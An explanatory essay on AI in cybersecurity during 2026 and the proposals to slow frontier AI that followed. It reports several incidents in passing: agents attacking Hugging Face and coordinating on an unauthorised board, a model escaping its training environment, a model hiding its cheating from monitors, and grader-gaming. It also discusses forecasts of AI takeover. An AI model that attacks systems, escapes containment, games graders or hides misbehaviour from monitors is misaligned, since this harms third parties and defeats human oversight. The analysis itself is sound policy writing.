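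Central banks, government agencies, hospitals and operators of critical infrastructure were outside the Glasswing programme, according to the security company Propelex. A hospital that runs Windows still benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, so Propelex goes too far in concluding that Glasswing did nothing to reduce these organisations' exposure. But the hospital could not use the model to check its own systems. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations such as hospitals and water plants had only months to prepare (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Anthropic started a programme for defenders of industrial systems in October (Kovacs, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, 2026), six months after the first partners got the model.

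The head start was also short. If GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview, Anthropic's partners had little more than two weeks before OpenAI released it on 23 April. Sceptics quoted by Epoch AI point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that its launch caused no catastrophe, and they conclude that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. They may be right, but GPT-5.5 came with safeguards, and a few months without a catastrophe are weak evidence about rare disasters.

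### More flaws than people can repair

Within about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Security firms checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated serious, and about 91% were real.

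Finding flaws used to be the slow part of the work, but now the slow part is confirming each flaw, writing a report, designing a patch (an update that repairs the flaw) and getting users to install it. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

By industry convention, whoever finds a flaw normally waits 90 days before publishing it, to give the developer time to fix it. Anthropic reported in May that the serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. That average can include only flaws already patched, so it can't be compared directly with the 90-day deadline. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. If the other 455 each took the full 90 days, the average would be 79 days.

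The public log of open-source findings shows how the backlog grew. The May figures come from Anthropic and the Cloud Security Alliance, the September figures from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and the November figures from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| Open-source software | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
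|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Marked as fixed | 97 | 202 | 217 |
| Share fixed | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, concluded that Glasswing was overwhelming maintainers. In some ways, the log makes the repair record look worse than it is. Most findings had not reached a maintainer by September, so nobody could have repaired them. Maintainers also patch some flaws without announcing it. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) objects that the log leaves out repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. This omission is large, because Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws in total by October (The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026)).

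Even so, the bottleneck is real. In three weeks, companies used a weaker, publicly available Anthropic model to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code, or about 700 a week. Open-source maintainers recorded about seven a week between April and November. The comparison is rough because the companies may have been fixing easier flaws, but they also had paid staff and didn't need to wait for outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic later began sending unchecked reports to maintainers who volunteered to receive them, which removes one delay but gives the maintainers more work. The project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 such reports, according to VulnCheck.

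It is too early to say how many attacks the head start prevented. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knew of attackers using only two. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates and nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, many of them using cheap open models. But none of these attacks used a new flaw, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Criminals were getting in through old flaws that organisations already knew how to repair, so the attacks are little evidence of whether Glasswing found the new ones in time.

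### HAWK, a cheap failure

A digital signature lets a computer check that a website or message is genuine. Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could forge most of the signatures in use today, so in 2022 the US standards agency NIST asked cryptographers for new signature methods. One candidate, HAWK, survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 in computing costs. The Anthropic researcher who worked with it was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key by a factor of about 67 million, from 2^64 steps to 2^38 (Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026)). Larger versions remained impractical to break. HAWK's designers could have restored the original strength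 by doubling the size of the keys, but this would have removed much of its appeal.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Nobody had to change any software, because nobody was using HAWK yet.

This is the kind of trial and error Morone and Woodhouse recommend, because the error was bearable and the feedback was quick and clear. The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that the attack was easy to check because anyone could run it against a weaker version of the scheme. Feedback was slower when Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a simplified form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The model found the improvement in a week, but two researchers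 needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green said there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was moving to new cryptography and needed to know which of the new methods were sound. His argument holds for methods that are still candidates, but the same AI can also attack the old methods while some people still use them.

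### Weaknesses in cryptography already in use

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered that some of the cryptography used on the internet is weaker than people had thought. According to the joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the flaws are in the mathematics and had been there from the start. Programmers therefore have to replace the cryptographic method rather than just correct a line of code, and everyone who communicates with them has to support the new one.

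The companies named no algorithm, kept their methods secret and said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. Three US agencies had also seen no immediate, widespread threat on 2 December, but one of them, the National Security Agency, warned separately that day of "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information (The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026)). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the conflicting warnings rattled markets. Secrecy makes an attack harder to copy but also prevents outsiders from estimating how much harm the attack could do.

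A replacement already exists because NIST and cryptographers around the world had spent nearly a decade choosing methods that quantum computers could not break. The companies say that the new weaknesses don't affect NIST's standards. Without that preparation, the search for a replacement might have had to begin in 2026.

Installing the replacement will still take time. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch their own systems over several years, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, starting with the most important systems. Both are rich companies with expert staff, and they knew about the problem before almost anyone else, so a small bank or a maker of cheap internet-connected cameras will probably take much longer. If the weaknesses let someone read encrypted messages, switching won't protect messages that an attacker has already copied, because the copies keep their old encryption.

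### How long each repair took

| Case | Danger appeared | Protection | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious open-source flaws that maintainers patched quickly | Spring 2026 | Patched by 22 May | Two weeks on average, plus the time users took to install the patch |
| Other open-source findings | By 22 May 2026 | No recorded repair by 2 November | More than five months so far |
| HAWK | By June 2026 | Withdrawn on 29 July | One to two months |
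| AI that can break into a hardened network | November 2026 | No general remedy yet | Still open |
| Weak cryptography in use | Before December 2026, exact date secret | First half of 2027, for the two companies' own systems | One to seven months after the announcement, and longer since the discovery |

The second row covers at least 20,700 findings, even if every repair, duplicate and withdrawal in the November log came from the May batch. Some of these are surely false alarms or trivial.

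AI found the problems quickly in every case, but the number of people who then had to act varied widely. A few designers could withdraw HAWK, and Mozilla could repair Firefox with its own staff. The open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by May were spread across 281 projects. Replacing weak cryptography involves nearly every organisation that uses computers.

No single fix would secure Zero Energy, because the models searched for their own way in and would presumably search for another if AISI closed that one. The NCSC responded by advising organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Organisations that take weeks to test each update would have to change how they work to follow this advice.

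### Whether software favours defence in the long run

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak writes that he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the end. He argues that much software is insecure because companies earn money from new features, while a security flaw costs them nothing until someone exploits it, and even then other people often bear the losses. The typesetting program TeX is nearly free of bugs because its author, Donald Knuth, stopped adding features in 1990 and has only made repairs since. If AI makes programming almost free, other developers won't have to choose between features and repairs. Eventually AI may also help them prove mathematically that complex programs behave as intended.

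Barak also thinks AI could do the tedious work that small organisations neglect, such as installing updates and watching for intruders at night. A city hall that can't afford a full-time security team might be able to afford an AI agent.

Defenders also benefit because a repaired flaw stays repaired. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and each year defenders remove half of the remaining flaws while new code adds 50. The number of flaws will fall towards 100. But if developers use AI to write ten times as much code of the same quality, they will add 500 flaws a year and the total will stay at 1,000. Barak's forecast therefore depends on AI writing safer code as well as finding old mistakes.

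He accepts that attackers may gain in the short run because they may adopt AI sooner. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued similarly in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A criminal loses little if an AI agent crashes a victim's server, but a hospital that gives an agent control of its network could lose access to its own records.

Old systems that nobody patches are the harder problem for Barak. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, blamed the coming danger on flaws that people had "tolerated for far too long" (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). His agency says that years of "tech on the cheap" have left British organisations open to attack, and it expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*).

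Suppose a million devices run the same faulty program. The owners of 900,000 install a patch as soon as it comes out, and the rest never do. If the developer writes the patch in 14 days instead of 90, those 900,000 devices are protected 76 days earlier. The other 100,000 gain nothing and may be at greater risk, because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw is. An AI agent could install many of the missing updates, but some old devices no longer get any, and their owners would have to buy new ones.

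Barak suggests that if AI agents look after many systems, protecting those systems may partly mean protecting the AI they share. One update could then defend thousands of organisations overnight, including many that had never patched anything before. But a flaw in the shared AI could let an attacker into all of them at once, much as a single fire at Browns Ferry disabled safety equipment that was supposed to fail independently. Break-ins might become rarer, but the worst one could do much more damage.

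## From adapting to slowing down: incidents and proposals of 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI still expected society to deal with AI's dangers mainly by adapting. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, compared AI to the car, which became broadly beneficial only after societies added seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests. They mentioned slowing down only as something an international organisation might one day coordinate. By the end of September, OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models, and Altman had publicly backed a rival's call for the whole industry to slow down.

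Developers changed their minds partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems they were building. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, because no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They did not ask for the slowdown to begin immediately.

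The same month, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and coordinated on an unauthorised message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 agents took part over six days (Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026)), but they injured nobody and did very little economic damage.

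In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for concern, this incident and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its safety policy. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. In Planned Obsolescence's *the hugging face attack surprised me*, one of METR's investigators called the attack a major warning shot and feared that it might be the last.

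### A forecast of much larger damage

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that people should not judge the attack by the damage it did, because agents that were just as willing to misbehave but more capable could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of such agents could take over the entire internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also said that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

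This is a forecast for March to September 2027, and it implies a sharp jump in the cost of failure. Even if the July attack cost as much as $10 million in staff time and repairs, a $200 billion failure would cost 20,000 times as much. If the worst loss doubled each year, it would take about 14 years to grow that much. Amodei must therefore expect AI to cross a threshold beyond which attacks spread too fast for people to stop.

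The rapid gains in AISI's cyber tests make part of this plausible, but nobody was defending the hardened network in those tests. Keeping control of much of the internet while thousands of security teams fight back is far harder.

The forecast also assumes that models will keep misbehaving about as often as they become more capable. If developers heed the warning and fix the problem, the disaster won't happen, and nobody will be able to tell whether Amodei's forecast was wrong or his warning prevented the disaster.

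Other people mostly judged the danger in general, which doesn't test the dollar figure. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's call within a day, while Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had spoken against slowing down two days earlier (Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). All four have money at stake, and a slowdown might leave Nvidia with unsold chips. Paul Christiano was more alarmed than Amodei. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November Christiano wanted a pause and thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, but it also reports that there are many sceptics. Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

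### What the companies proposed and did

Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023. Models then could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying their dangers would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. The models of 2026 misbehave in ways researchers can study, so extra time is more useful. He believed that another year or two, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

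His plan had three parts. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly an employee's access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished products. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to letting evaluators in and has since begun working with them.

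*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. To limit how fast AI could improve itself, the law would also make companies wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to make future models more capable. The government could block a release, or even training inside a company, if the risk to the public was too high.

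*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports that Amodei compared the waiting period to a control rod. Unlike a control rod, which can stop a reactor completely, a waiting period lets researchers keep working with last month's model.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the main purposes were to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no particular security incident had prompted the delay (Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

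OpenAI paused training in September after a research model escaped a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a question. As at Three Mile Island, the response failed even though the alarm worked. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand (TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026)).

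OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. It said it would resume after checking its repairs and completing further tests, and would restart the escaped model's training from scratch. OpenAI later said that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It still released a new flagship model in mid-November, about seven weeks after announcing the pause.

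On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a more general rule. AI companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would raise the limit as safety methods and people's abilities improved. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. OpenAI wants limits even for AI with the right goals, because people may be unable to control something they can't understand (Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

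### Perplexity as a speedometer

A limit on ability needs a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from an enormous collection of documents. Researchers calculate it from the loss:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the word that actually came next)

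perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in two in one sentence, and one in eight in another. The average loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, so the model is as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely words. Lower is better. (Real models predict pieces of words, but the calculation is the same.)

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and published OpenAI's figures even though they would help competitors. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, tests of particular skills go out of date as models master them, but loss has remained a good guide to progress.

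Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's figures too, but he thought basing a limit on loss had three drawbacks.

The most obvious problem with using loss as a measure is that it ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and now produces much of a model's ability. According to Lorica and the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 (*OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应*, 2026), Kaplan compared several OpenAI models using a general capability score.

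| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit set just below o3's loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan also thinks a company could easily make its loss look worse without making its model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a model could be very capable without using the letter Z. Suppose that one word in 200 contains a Z, and a model with a perplexity of 4 gives each such word a probability of one in a billion. Its perplexity rises to about 4.4, but it is otherwise just as capable. An inspector would notice a missing letter but would probably miss some subtler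 tricks.

Kaplan's third objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning if only pretraining were limited. He thinks this would be a bad result because reinforcement learning is more likely to give a model the wrong goals. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. The experiment on OpenAI's o3 somewhat supports this worry, since the model's behaviour depended increasingly during training on what it inferred its grader would reward.

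Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than this suggests, since both would use perplexity together with other measurements. Pachocki had already acknowledged that it misses advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Kaplan would add measurements of a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues think a limit on perplexity would be useful, but less so than other ways of slowing down.

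### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models AI development as a loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. It estimates how much a given rule, if companies adopted it, would delay milestones such as AI that can fully automate AI research and, later, AI that can do nearly all office work.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports modeling in which Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the group thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so training that starts in January can use everything Anthropic's researchers have learned since November.

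Waiting periods do more, because they slow the research itself.

| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The last column comes from Gould and Bostock, who used the same group's model, so it isn't independent confirmation. Lifland's figures in the second row are for waits of 60 to 90 days. They assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which makes it stricter than the rule in Anthropic's experiment. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

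The delay grows beyond the waiting period because researchers with older models make slower progress, so the next model also comes later. But they lose only the new model's advantage over the old one. If better models make research 10% faster each month, working with a model that is two weeks out of date slows research by only about 4%.

None of this comes close to the year or two Amodei wanted. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of waiting delays superintelligence by 2.6 days with the short wait and 2.1 days with the longer one. A year's delay would need waits of about six months, or more if the ratio keeps falling. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at how inadequate he found the 14-day offer. He had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near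 the Grand Canyon, and now thought 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

The benefit of a delay depends on how people use it. In the economic scenario where a laboratory halves the danger every three months by putting all its computing power into safety research, a delay of 126 days would remove about 60% of the danger, 37 days about 25%, and three days about 2%. Anthropic is not putting all its computing power into safety, so the real gains would be smaller.

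A month would give society outside the laboratories time to install many overdue security updates, but not to pass a law. Even four months would be less time than thousands of open-source flaws had already gone without a recorded repair.

The estimate of two or three days somewhat understates the value of the training delay, though. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent the theft of its next model, the delay will have been worthwhile even if superintelligence arrives on the same date. Lifland also sees value in practising with a short waiting period before anyone needs a long one. These are good reasons for Anthropic to delay training, but the delay doesn't give anyone else much more time to adapt.

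### Who would check, and with what power

Karpf objects that Amodei is asking the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervision works because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. He also doubts that evaluators would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator earning a fifth of that would work alongside people with the same skills and would eventually apply to join them. If evaluators were paid as much as staff, the money would probably come from people who had invested in Anthropic.

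This is a strong objection to voluntary evaluators, but a weaker one to Amodei's November proposal, which would make them compulsory and let the government stop a dangerous project. INPO's work at nuclear plants shows that inspectors from the industry can still be useful, at least when a government regulator is also watching. METR's investigation of the July attack is also encouraging, because it found about 700 agents where earlier accounts had described one or two. However, METR could not have forced OpenAI to allow the investigation.

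Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with every safety law. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees but doubts that liability alone is enough. Many steamboat owners could not pay their victims, hardly any company could pay for hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and after an irrecoverable failure there would be nobody left to sue.

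A more basic gap in OpenAI's plan is that it does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to one that didn't, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the plan a fancy way of saying there are no limits. OpenAI does say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This test is sensible, but Google's training accident showed that a model can stop mentioning its cheating while it cheats more, so a company could pass the test while its monitoring missed the cheating.

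Antitrust law makes it harder for companies to agree on a limit, because those that jointly decide to develop their products more slowly may be acting as a cartel, even if they mean well. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI within a week of Amodei's first essay. The subscribers alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement.

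A company can still slow down by itself, as Anthropic did, but it risks losing customers, which is why OpenAI says it wants shared rules. A law that imposed the same limit on everyone would remove the need for a private agreement. Publishing loss figures may also help, since in the economic model of two competing firms, restraint was easier when each could see what the other was doing.

### Rivals abroad and what governments agreed

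If American companies slow down, Chinese ones might catch up. Amodei opposes a full pause partly for this reason and wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

Lifland thinks the lead is much too short, because making superintelligence safe could take many years. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, it would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

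The strongest open models, many of them Chinese, trail the leading closed models by roughly four to seven months. A 60-day waiting period that delayed American companies by four months could erase most or all of that lead. The lead might shrink by less, because companies that learn from the leaders' public models would slow down too. Even so, a delay of one or two years would almost certainly need China's cooperation.

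Governments have shown that they can intervene quickly. In June 2026, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for about 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to Parekh. But it only controlled access to finished models, and the companies could keep developing new ones. When Amodei called for pacing in September, neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the idea.

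By early December, the White House had arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help one country warn the other about an attack like the one in July, but it does not oblige either to slow down. The White House's Accord on Super Intelligence had also recommended that the rest of the industry adopt measures similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in November. The US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.
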